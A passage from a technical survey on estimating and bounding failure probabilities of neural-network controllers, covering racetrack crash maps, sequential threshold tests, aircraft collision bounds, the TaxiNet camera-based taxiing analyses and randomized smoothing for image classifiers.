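For example, suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at two cells per step, with two free cells ahead, and can't steer. Each attempt to brake has a probability of 0.8 of slowing the car by one cell per step. Consider a network that always brakes. If its first attempt succeeds, the car has one free cell left and crashes only if the next two attempts both fail. If the first attempt fails, the car uses up both free cells and can no longer stop in time. The crash probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2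 × 0.2 = 0.232. A network that waits one step before braking always crashes. The two networks thus produce different chains from the same decision process.

The Racetrack networks were small, with 15 inputs (such as position, velocity and distances to the walls), two hidden layers of 64 units and nine outputs. Gros and colleagues trained them by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from trial runs to predict the total future reward of each action. A network gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for crashing, and later rewards counted for less. The networks learned to stand still or drive in circles when the crash penalty was larger, and to crash quickly when it was smaller. The training score is therefore a poor guide to safety, and the crash probability has to be measured separately.

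### What the crash maps revealed

Gros and colleagues estimated the probability that a car starting at rest would crash, and the probability that it would reach the goal, from every cell of the track. They required an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence and stopped each run after 10,000 steps. They coloured each cell by its result. On the smallest of three tracks, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over large areas.

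These maps show local failures that were not visible in the training scores and would be lost in a single average. On Barto-big, the average training reward and the overall chance of reaching the goal both rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training. But the extra training also created an area near the start where that chance fell below 25%. On Ring, a network whose training runs always began at the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part of the track. Starting the training runs from random cells fixed this.

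The group also tested the Barto-big network on a more slippery road, where accelerations failed 50% of the time instead of 20%. Some failures are unavoidable on such a road, so they used an exhaustive model checker to calculate the best chance any driver could have of reaching the goal. The network matched that chance only near the goal line. This comparison shows how much of the risk comes from the network, but it requires a model small enough to check exhaustively.

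Sampling continued to work on much larger models. When Gros and colleagues divided each cell of Barto-big into 25 smaller ones, the number of states rose to almost 150 million, but the number of runs per starting cell hardly changed. Each run took longer because the car had more cells to cross. The number of runs depended mainly on the network's quality. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always finished needed few runs, while half-trained networks needed many.

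The maps have limits as safety evidence. They cover a tiny share of the 150 million states, since the enlarged grid has only 24,750 cells, including walls, and every test starts at zero speed. The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to one cell in twenty could be wrong by more than 0.01. Even a cell with no observed crashes could have a crash probability of nearly 1%. The simulation also has no other traffic, and the network receives the car's exact position instead of a camera image.

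### Verdicts from a few dozen runs

Zarei and colleagues tested whether the probability that a system satisfied a property was above or below a threshold. Their first system was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. The car started at a random position and speed, and the property was that it reached the top within a time limit. In the second system, a network with seven hidden layers of five neurons controlled an electromagnet to keep a magnet at a randomly chosen height. The property was that the total position error over five seconds stayed within a limit.

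| Property | Probability of satisfying it | Average runs per test |
|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the top within 4 seconds | below 0.3 | 2.2 to 34 |
| Car reaches the top within 7 seconds | between 0.3 and 0.6 | 4 to 120 |
| Car reaches the top within 10 seconds | between 0.6 and 0.9 | 4.3 to 160 |
| Magnet's total error stays below 1.00 | below 0.5 | 2.5 to 16 |
| Magnet's total error stays below 1.05 | below 0.5 | 3.1 to 36 |
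| Magnet's total error stays below 1.10 | between 0.5 and 0.7 | 6.6 to 330 |

The table follows the paper's algorithm, which tests whether the probability is below the threshold. The accompanying text gives some results the opposite meaning. It states that the magnet's error stays below 1.05 with a probability of at least 0.5 but does not stay below 1.10 with that probability, which is impossible because any error below 1.05 is also below 1.10.

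The walking robot, the hardest case, had a controller with two layers of 400 neurons that set six torques at the ankles, knees and hips. According to Zarei and colleagues, these layers were too large for the best sound verifiers of the time. The property required the robot to walk a set distance, 2.4 or 3.0, within five seconds without falling, tilting by more than 45 degrees or drifting too far sideways. The tests took between 6.5 and 160 runs on average.

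The paper is unclear about which thresholds these tests used. Its table lists them as 0.02, 0.12 and 0.20, but the text gives these numbers as the permitted failure probabilities, which would make the thresholds 0.98, 0.88 and 0.80. The run counts fit neither version. For the distance of 2.4, one test at 5% significance ended after 6.7 runs on average. But under the stopping rule, a test can't conclude that a probability is below 0.20 or above 0.80 in fewer than 14 runs, and the opposite conclusions would contradict other rows of the table. The study shows that sampling can be applied to such a robot, but it doesn't establish how reliably the robot walks.

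Even the strictest possible threshold, 0.98, would be a weak safety claim. A robot that just met it would violate the property about 14 times an hour if every five seconds of walking were like the first five. The car and magnet controllers were tested against thresholds of at most 0.9. Zarei and colleagues could have run much stricter tests, since the magnet simulation took about a sixth of a second per run and 2,995 runs would have taken about eight minutes. But the controllers would have failed them. The magnet controller failed to meet even the loosest error limit in at least 30% of runs.

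### A stopping rule that breaks its promise

The number of runs varied because the algorithm checks after each batch whether it can stop. It compares the share of runs that passed with the threshold. If the share is higher, it computes the probability that a system exactly at the threshold would pass at least that many runs; if the share is lower, it computes the probability that such a system would pass at most that many. It stops when this probability falls to the chosen significance level α. Zarei and colleagues state that the verdict is then correct with probability at least 1 − α, unless the system's true probability of passing equals the threshold, and that the method needs no indifference region.

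Each of these probabilities is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance, but the algorithm recalculates it after every batch. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this breaks the guarantee. It uses a threshold of 0.5, a significance level of 0.05, batches of one run, and a system that passes with probability 0.499, so the correct verdict is "below 0.5".

If the first five runs all pass, the algorithm stops with the wrong verdict, since 0.5^5 is 0.031. It also stops wrongly if seven of the first eight runs pass, because a system at the threshold would do at least that well with probability 9/256, or 0.035. The one failure must be among the first five runs, since the algorithm would otherwise have stopped already. There are five such sequences, so the probability of a wrong verdict by the eighth run is

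0.499^5 + 5 × 0.501 × 0.499^7 ≈ 0.0502.

This already exceeds the promised error rate of 0.05, and including the many longer sequences that end in the wrong verdict by run 23 gives about 0.11. As the true probability approaches 0.5, the error rate approaches one half. A test that is right 95% of the time at both 0.499 and 0.501 needs about 330,000 runs on average, so no valid rule could decide such a close case after five runs.

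The published verdicts for the car and the magnet are probably still right. Zarei and colleagues repeated every test 100 times, and in 47 of the 48 settings at least 98 repetitions agreed with the majority. The exception was the magnet with an error limit of 1.10, a threshold of 0.5 and a significance level of 0.05, where only 92 agreed. Eight or more disagreements would occur by chance about 13% of the time if the error rate were exactly 5%, so this doesn't prove that the rule failed there. But a user who runs the test once on a borderline system can't check the result against 99 other repetitions.

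A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using Wald's test with an indifference region. A tester can also keep checking without an indifference region if all the checks share one error budget. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) use such a budget in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* for a series of batches whose number they don't know in advance. Each batch uses a fixed fraction of the remaining budget. If the fraction is one half and the total is 0.05, the batches get 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, which never add up to more than 0.05.

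For a threshold test, the tester could check after 36 runs, then after 72, 144 and so on, using a smaller significance level each time so that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 5% over all the checks together. The number of runs should double each time, because with equal batches the significance levels would shrink so fast that a system close to the threshold might never get a verdict. The number of extra runs can be small. With a threshold of 0.9 and no failures, this version accepts after 36 runs, while the original algorithm accepts after 29.

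### Enclosing the network's outputs instead

Some controllers are small enough to analyze with a method that leaves no sampling error. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies such a method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The researchers' aim was to bound the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

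They first divided the space of possible inputs into cells. For each cell c, a sound verifier found a set A(c) that includes every advisory the network could give anywhere in that cell. If the set contained several advisories, they split the cell further, down to a minimum size. They then treated the cells as the states of a Markov decision process and computed an upper bound on the collision probability from each one:

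P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × (largest P(c′) among the cells that outcome i can reach).

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations by the two aircraft. Cells in the collision zone have P = 1. The formula assumes the worst advisory in the set and the worst cell that each outcome could reach, so the bound can be too high but not too low. With large cells, it is too high to be useful. In a simplified version with a fixed vertical speed for the other aircraft, the first attempt used 340,000 cells and gave a bound of 1. Splitting the critical areas more finely, for a total of 12 million cells, reduced the bound to 0.0268.

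For the full problem, Katz and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.0605, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft would come within 500 feet horizontally. Under their model of how the aircraft move, the bound holds for every starting state in the range they considered. Sampling could reach the same figure at 95% confidence with 49 runs without a failure, but only for one chosen distribution of starting states. Computing the enclosure took about ten days on nine processor cores, for networks with four inputs and five layers of 25 units. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and colleagues say it won't scale to images.

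Sound verifiers have improved since then. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools that verify a network together with the system it controls. In 2026, four tools worked on the same 12 benchmark problems as in 2025. One problem involves a simple vehicle whose controller has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so a layer wider than the walking robot's no longer rules out verification by itself. But the vehicle has only four state variables, compared with the robot's 25 joint variables, and the benchmark covers starting positions within 0.05 of each other in each direction. The report still lists very large networks as an unsolved problem.

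Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check only one decision at a time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include a 16-layer image classifier and vision transformers. A typical task is to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under any small change to one given image. Such a proof doesn't show whether a car that uses the classifier will crash. The paper also notes that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so borderline verdicts can depend on rounding. Sampling avoids this problem if the tester runs the actual software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) notes that one entrant, NNV, also offers a statistical method, based on conformal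 prediction, that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Choices with no known probabilities

The 0.0605 bound depends on assumptions about the pilots. Katz and colleagues assumed that at each step the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. They also assumed that the pilot receiving the advice accelerates in the opposite direction 20% of the time. The calculation has no sampling error, but the bound may not hold if real pilots behave differently.

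Racetrack avoided this difficulty because the network made every decision. If a second driver joins the road, the network chooses only its own car's actions, so there is again no single failure probability to estimate by sampling. If a sound verifier allowed the other driver to do anything physically possible, some sequence of actions would probably cause a collision, as Katz and colleagues observe for aircraft, and the verdict would be as uninformative as it was for the fuel controller's sensor faults.

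D'Argenio and colleagues sample whole strategies, each of which specifies one action for every state. They represent each strategy by a 32-bit number to save memory. The simulator hashes this number with the current state to select an action, so the same strategy always makes the same choice in the same state. They estimate each strategy's results from many runs and divide the permitted error among the strategies. They developed the method to find good trade-offs between several goals, but a tester could also use it to look for dangerous behaviour by other drivers.

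There are usually far too many strategies to test each one. If another driver can brake or not brake in each of 40 situations, there are 2^40 strategies, about a trillion, while 32-bit numbers can represent only about four billion. D'Argenio and colleagues explain that any finite sample may miss the best strategy, so sampling gives a guaranteed bound in only one direction. For other drivers, the tester is looking for the most dangerous strategy. If the worst strategy in the sample causes a crash in at least 3% of runs, the tester knows that the worst-case crash probability is 3% or more, but sampling can't provide the upper limit that a safety claim needs.

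## An aircraft taxiing by camera: from image errors to system failure

The neural-network controllers in the previous section received exact positions and speeds. An aircraft that steers by camera has to estimate its position from images, and the same position can produce very different images depending on the light, the weather and the markings on the ground. TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, makes such estimates for an aircraft moving along a taxiway or runway. From each image it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line.

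In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed a 24-layer version of the network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. A sound verifier would need a mathematical description of every image the camera could take, which nobody has. They therefore sampled only the camera and the network, and calculated the behaviour of the rest of the system exactly.

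### Replacing the camera with a table of error rates

The team first divided the aircraft's possible states into cells. There are five positions (far left, left, centre, right and far right), each 3.2 metres wide, and three headings (nose left, straight and nose right), each about 23 degrees wide. It counts as a failure if the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centreline, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees, which makes it difficult to manoeuvre.

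Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions and headings. The team ran TaxiNet on all of them and counted how often it gave each answer for each true cell. The result is a confusion matrix, which developers routinely use to evaluate classifiers. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports nose left | Network reports nose right |
|---|---|---|---|
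| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Nose left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Nose right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row contains 7,035 images. Dividing each count by this total gives 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, 2,139/7,035 = 0.304 and 148/7,035 = 0.021. These three numbers replace the camera and the network whenever the modelled aircraft points straight ahead. The table has nine entries however many parameters the network has.

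TaxiNet's heading is correct for 69.99% of the images, a modest score given that a program that always answered "straight" would be correct for 63%. A second matrix gives the error rates for position, where the accuracy is 62.39%. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent once the true cell is known. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that a joint matrix would be more precise.

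The remaining parts of the model are simple rules. The controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right, depending on the two estimates. If the aircraft is pointing straight, a right turn moves it one cell to the right and leaves its nose pointing right. A left turn then straightens it, while a second right turn takes it past 35 degrees.

For example, suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight. It wrongly turns right if the network reports "centre" and "nose left", which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if the network reports a position on the left and any heading except "nose right", which adds 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010, for a total of 0.266. The same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.121 for a wrong left turn, so even from this ideal position the aircraft stays on course only 61% of the time.

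Repeating this for every cell produces a Markov chain. The team used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such chains without sampling, to find the probability of failure within a chosen number of steps.

Using a separate error rate for each cell avoids one of the problems with closed loops. If the controller makes the aircraft drift to the right, the model uses the error rates for the right-hand cells more often, even if the dataset has few such images. However, the model applies the same error rates throughout a cell. It therefore uses the same rates for an aircraft 1.5 metres from the line as for one exactly on it, although the network may confuse "centre" with "right" much more often for the first.

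### The run-time guard and the failure probabilities

The team also tested a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for rules about the network's internal values that coincided with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, which combines eight conditions on individual neurons, matched 755 images, and the network's error exceeded the limit on all of them. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

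Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the guard. Heading accuracy on these is 76%, up from 69.99% on all images, and position accuracy rises from 62.39% to 65.78%. The guard is fairly crude, since 840 of the 1,983 images it rejects had correct heading estimates, according to the counts in the two heading matrices.

PRISM computed lower failure probabilities with the guard than without it. The following values come from working through the published model, with the aircraft starting in the centre and pointing straight. The paper's time limits of N = 4 and N = 30 allow 3 and 29 steering decisions, respectively.

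| Failure | Decisions | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 29 | about 25% | about 13% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 29 | about 21% | about 14% |

An aircraft that fails almost half the time within 29 decisions is unfit for use. The figures also reflect the coarse model, in which one wrong turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole cell, while a real controller could make a small correction. The difference between the two columns is more informative than the values themselves. A gain of six percentage points in heading accuracy, together with a smaller gain in position accuracy, can roughly halve the probability of failure.

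### Errors that never appeared in the data

The probabilities in the matrices are estimates from a finite number of images. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT, which treats each error rate as unknown. It derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the error rates, then searches for the smallest and largest failure probabilities consistent with the counts at the chosen confidence level.

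PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for N = 30, but FACT could not handle N above 4 within two hours. The intervals therefore cover only three steering decisions, far fewer than a taxi run requires. A tester could instead compute a confidence interval for each error rate and have the model use the worst values in these intervals at every step. The resulting bound would be more pessimistic, but easy to compute for a model with so few cells.

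To reach even N = 4, the team left out every error that had not occurred in the data. For example, the heading matrix contains a zero because none of the 2,101 images with the nose to the left produced the answer "nose right". By the zero-failure formula, this is consistent at 95% confidence with an error rate of up to 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. Such an error can be disastrous in the model, because if the network also reports that the aircraft is in the centre, the controller turns further left and the aircraft passes 35 degrees in a single step.

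The omission has little effect on the published result. Including this error at a rate of 0.14% would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the 1.7% in the table, because the errors that did occur are far more common. Păsăreanu and colleagues also checked the heading property at N = 3 with the missing errors included and found almost the same interval, though the calculation took 141 seconds instead of six.

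Including unobserved errors would matter much more for a better network, because more of its remaining risk would come from errors that did not appear in the test data. If a network answered correctly on all 11,108 images, a model that left out unobserved errors would give a failure probability of zero for a taxi run of any length. But the data would still allow a 0.14% chance of confusing left with right in each image with the nose to the left. At that rate, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 such images is 76%.

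The position data include a rare error of this kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that TaxiNet doesn't mistake the left side of the centreline for the right or vice versa, but their matrix records eight such mistakes, four in each direction. The guard rejects all four images in which the network mistook left for right, so the guarded interval analysis treats this error as impossible. But the 2,168 remaining images from the left cell are still consistent with an error rate of about 0.14%.

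Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a formal proof could rule out the unobserved errors. A proof that "nose left" is never mistaken for "nose right" would have to cover every image the camera could take with the nose to the left, which again requires the missing description of the camera's inputs.

### Errors that last for more than one image

The model draws each step's error independently. But consecutive images from a moving aircraft are nearly identical, so whatever confuses the network in one is probably still there in the next.

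Suppose the aircraft has wrongly turned right and is now one cell to the right of centre, pointing right. It should turn left. If it goes straight twice instead, it leaves the taxiway. According to the matrices, it goes straight with a probability of 0.199 at the first decision and 0.172 at the second. The model multiplies these probabilities to get 0.034, or about 1 in 29. Now suppose that a shadow across the centreline causes the first of these two errors, and causes the same error in the next image. The aircraft then leaves the taxiway whenever the first error occurs, which is about 1 time in 5.

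The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it counts images without recording their order. The gap in failure probability grows with the number of consecutive errors that a failure requires. If a failure requires five wrong answers in a row, each with a probability of 10%, independent errors cause one in 1 sequence out of 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 if the cause of the error lasts through all five images.

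Persistent errors can also make failure less likely. If a single wrong answer is enough to cause a failure and each image has a 1% error rate, 63% of 100-image runs fail when errors are independent. If the same errors are concentrated so that every image in an affected run is wrong, only 1% of runs fail. An assessor therefore can't correct for persistence by adding a standard safety margin.

There is good evidence that TaxiNet's errors can persist. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an earlier version with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and searches for failures. They connected VerifAI to the X-Plane flight simulator and varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of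 the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

Fremont and colleagues plotted the results against each condition and found several causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway near an intersection with another runway, where the usual markings disappear. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations vanished. When they gave the controller the true position and heading, every failed run they repeated met the requirement, so the network was responsible for all of these failures. Morning light and shadows last far longer than a 30-second run, and an intersection stays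 in view for many images.

Persistence also makes the guard's ten attempts less effective. The model assumes that each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179^10, or about 1 in 30 million. But if a shadow causes the rejection, all ten images contain it. In the extreme case where every cause lasts through all ten images, the system aborts 17.9% of the time. A shadow that misleads the network without matching any of the rules is more dangerous than one that triggers an abort, which is at least meant to be safe, because all the images pass.

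Switching to another component may work better than taking another picture. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a monitor for a similar system with two networks, each more accurate in different conditions. If the active network fails a check, the monitor switches to one that can perform adequately in the current conditions, or to a conventional fallback if neither can. The second network helps little if both rely on the same camera and the runway markings are hidden. In that case, much depends on whether the fallback has another source of information.

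### Bright and dark images

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the dataset is representative, meaning that the images for each cell are drawn independently from the distribution of images the camera will see in use. They also assume that this distribution does not change over time. They describe relaxing these assumptions as a challenging task for future research.

Independence matters even if the mix of conditions is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2,101 images with the nose to the left came from 50 taxi runs, each with its own light and weather. If a network makes no errors in these runs, the zero-failure formula with n = 50 shows only that fewer than 5.8% of runs have conditions that cause an error. The bound of 0.14% would apply only if each image came from an independent draw of the conditions.

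Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the Boeing images into a bright set and a dark set to examine differences that a single matrix does not show. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. In the dark set, when the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight, the network output "centre, nose left" more often than the correct answer. This is a consistent bias towards one side, and the controller responds by steering right.

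They then built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps. They assumed that the aircraft started centred and pointing straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and they assumed the worst case for the other starting positions.

| Light during the first and last 20 steps | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
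| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the single matrix, which describes an aircraft for which the light switches at random between day and dusk from one step to the next. If Watson and colleagues used the same images as the 2023 analysis, the overall accuracy of 69.99% implies that about 43% of them are bright. Averaging the bright and dark results in that proportion gives 0.33, so letting the light persist, as it realistically would, hardly changes the average in this case. But the pooled figure is wrong for an operator who sends the aircraft out at dusk, when the failure probability is 0.551, and for one who taxis only in good light, when it is 0.030.

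Nobody may know in advance how the light will change, which is another example of a choice without a probability. With so few cells, Watson and colleagues could bound the failure probability for every possible order of bright and dark periods. They looked for a condition on the aircraft's likely positions that limits the failure probability to ε over the next 20 steps in either light, and that still holds afterwards if the aircraft has not failed. The probability of failure over k such periods is then at most

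1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For a mixture of bright and dark periods, they proved this with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.67 after three periods. For bright periods alone, ε = 0.01 was enough, which gives a bound of 0.096 after ten periods. Watson and colleagues warn against taking such high failure probabilities literally because the model of the aircraft is so abstract.

The division into bright and dark addresses only one cause of persistent errors. Within each 20-step period, the model still draws every error afresh. The shadows that Fremont and colleagues discovered appear in bright, clear weather, so if they affect this version of TaxiNet too, the bright matrix would hide their effect. An assessor can add matrices for shadows and intersections, but only after someone discovers that they matter.

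### Sampling complete taxi runs

Simulating complete runs avoids the problem because a shadow stays in the picture for as long as it would on a real runway. Păsăreanu and colleagues observe that VerifAI can find counterexamples but can't provide guarantees, which is true when it concentrates its search on likely failures. But the 4,000 runs of Fremont and colleagues were random, so they also support an ordinary confidence interval. If they fixed the number of runs in advance, the probability of leaving the runway was between about 8% and 10% at 95% confidence. This interval requires the runs to be independent of each other, but not the images within a run.

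The interval applies only to the conditions that Fremont and colleagues chose. They sampled the time of day uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm, and let the aircraft start up to 8 metres from the centreline and at an angle of up to 30 degrees. These choices are useful for finding weaknesses, but few pilots would begin a taxi run like that, so we can infer little about normal operation from the resulting probability.

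Fremont and colleagues used the results of their search for failures to improve TaxiNet. They retrained it on the same number of images, but drew these from the full range of conditions in their tests. The aircraft met the requirement in 82% of about 4,000 new runs and left the runway in 3.9%. With another version, trained on images that covered the conditions more evenly, it met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. Performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but even this version still failed at the runway intersection.

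In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) used far fewer runs to answer a much narrower question. Their SAVER toolbox checks whether a network's output, or the behaviour of a system containing it, stays within a given set with a chosen probability. If it doesn't, the toolbox calculates how much larger the set must be. They used it to test a smaller taxiing network that takes reduced images. The simulated aircraft always started 5 metres from the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees, and after 100 metres it had to be within 1 metre of the line with at least 90% probability. The only disturbance was random noise in the pixels.

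The toolbox's two methods required 381 and 126 runs at 99.9% confidence. The 381 simulations took two hours, and the aircraft failed to meet the requirement. The toolbox then widened the 1-metre limit by 0.9 metres with the first method and 1.25 metres with the second.

The smaller increase has a weaker guarantee than it appears to. The first method uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality with a margin of 0.1. As the paper describes it, the toolbox looks for the limit that contains 90% of the observed runs. With that margin, this guarantees only that the true probability of a run falling within the limit is at least 80%. To guarantee 90%, the limit would have to contain every observed run.

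The second method uses the largest deviation among its 126 runs, so the limit of 2.25 metres holds with the stated probability of 90%. By the zero-failure formula, 66 runs would have been enough. Both results cover a single starting position with noisy pixels, without shadows, changes in the light or runway intersections.

### Allowing the network to be wrong in any way

A different analysis of TaxiNet uses no error rates to establish safety. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) assumed the network could give any answer at any time and calculated which sequences of answers would keep the aircraft safe. Their model had three positions and three headings.

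Developers can use the result to identify errors that don't matter. If the aircraft is to the right of the line with its nose pointing right, the network can safely report "right, nose right", "right, straight" or "centre, nose right". All three answers make the controller turn left. Developers can train and test the network against this looser requirement instead of counting every wrong cell as equally bad.

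The calculation also yields a run-time monitor that checks the network's outputs and aborts the taxi run before one of them can cause a failure. The team confirmed in PRISM that the modelled aircraft is always safe with this monitor, no matter how inaccurate the network is. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the taxi run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The team estimated this probability using error rates from the Boeing images.

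The guarantee depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. The monitor has seven states, the same as the number of combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. With five positions, both numbers are 13. This is possible because the model starts from a known position and every steering command has exactly one outcome. The controller's commands can be computed from the network's answers, and the aircraft's position from the commands, so the monitor can track the aircraft without any information about whether the answers were correct.

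A real aircraft needs a camera because it cannot reliably determine its position from its steering commands alone. Wind, worn tyres or an uneven surface would gradually move it away from the calculated position, and the monitor would then approve commands based on the wrong position.

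## An image classifier: estimating failure over the images met in use

The studies of TaxiNet sorted its images by the aircraft's position and the lighting. A network's errors can also depend on details that such labels don't capture, such as a reflection or camera sensor noise. To measure these effects, some researchers sample the images themselves, usually starting with small changes to a single image.

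### Sampling around one image

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a random small change to an image makes a network give a wrong answer. The tester chooses the distribution of changes, for instance one that shifts every pixel by a random amount up to some limit. Let s(x) be the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one, so that the network is wrong whenever s(x) ≥ 0. The probability to estimate is then P(s(X) ≥ 0), where X is a randomly changed copy of the image. Unlike a sound verifier's verdict, this probability distinguishes a network that fails on one changed copy in a thousand from one that fails on one in a billion.

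Such errors are often too rare to find by plain sampling, so Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting, which searches for them in stages. The program draws 10,000 changed images and keeps the 10% with the highest s. The lowest s among these becomes the cut-off. The program copies the kept images until it has 10,000 again, changes each copy at random without letting its s fall below the cut-off, and selects the top 10% once more. It stops when the cut-off reaches zero. If this takes six selections and 40% of the final set are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. Estimating an error rate ten times smaller takes one more round, while plain sampling would need ten times as many images.

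The team tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact verification is feasible for this network, and 172 of the properties have a counterexample. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, whereas plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight.

But splitting gives an estimate without a confidence bound. The images in the later rounds all descend from a few survivors, so they are not independent draws and the binomial formulas don't apply. If none of the early images lies near an isolated pocket of errors, the program may never reach it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against the method because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee.

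### From noise samples to a guarantee

Cohen and colleagues used sampling to rule out errors for every small change to an image. The technique, randomized smoothing, replaces a classifier f with a new one, g. For each image, g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the technique with a looser guarantee.

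Let p be the probability that f assigns class A to a noisy copy of the image, and suppose that someone changes the image by δ. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all classifiers with this value of p, the most fragile one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of class A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If this probability stays above one half, g still answers A. That is true for every change with

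‖δ‖ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The formula depends on the network only through p, and sampling can provide a lower bound on p. The published procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 fresh ones to bound its probability with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit at an error level of 0.001. If the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.999931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is about 3.81, the certified radius is 3.81σ. The paper gives roughly 100,000 as the number of samples needed for a 4σ radius, but its formula gives about 218,000. Even with a million copies all assigned to that class, the radius would be only 4.35σ. If 99% of the 100,000 copies are assigned to it, the radius is about 2.3σ.

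The tester generates the noise, so the sampled distribution is exactly the one in the theorem, and the mismatch between testing and use that weakens other bounds can't arise here. An unlucky draw can still produce a false certificate, with a probability of at most 0.001 for each image. Over 500 images, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 39%.

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the smoothed network was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images, and at a radius of 3.0 for 12%. A change of length 0.5 can alter 1,000 pixels by about 4 levels out of 255. The certificates don't depend on an operational profile, but the 49% figure applies only to images like those in the test set.

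Both methods date from before 2020, and certification has developed considerably since. Cohen and colleagues could call smoothing the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet at the time, but the 2026 competition for sound verifiers included vision transformers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to rotated and shifted images and to poisoned training data. It also cites a finding that smoothing shrinks the regions a classifier assigns to its classes, which makes accuracy uneven across classes.

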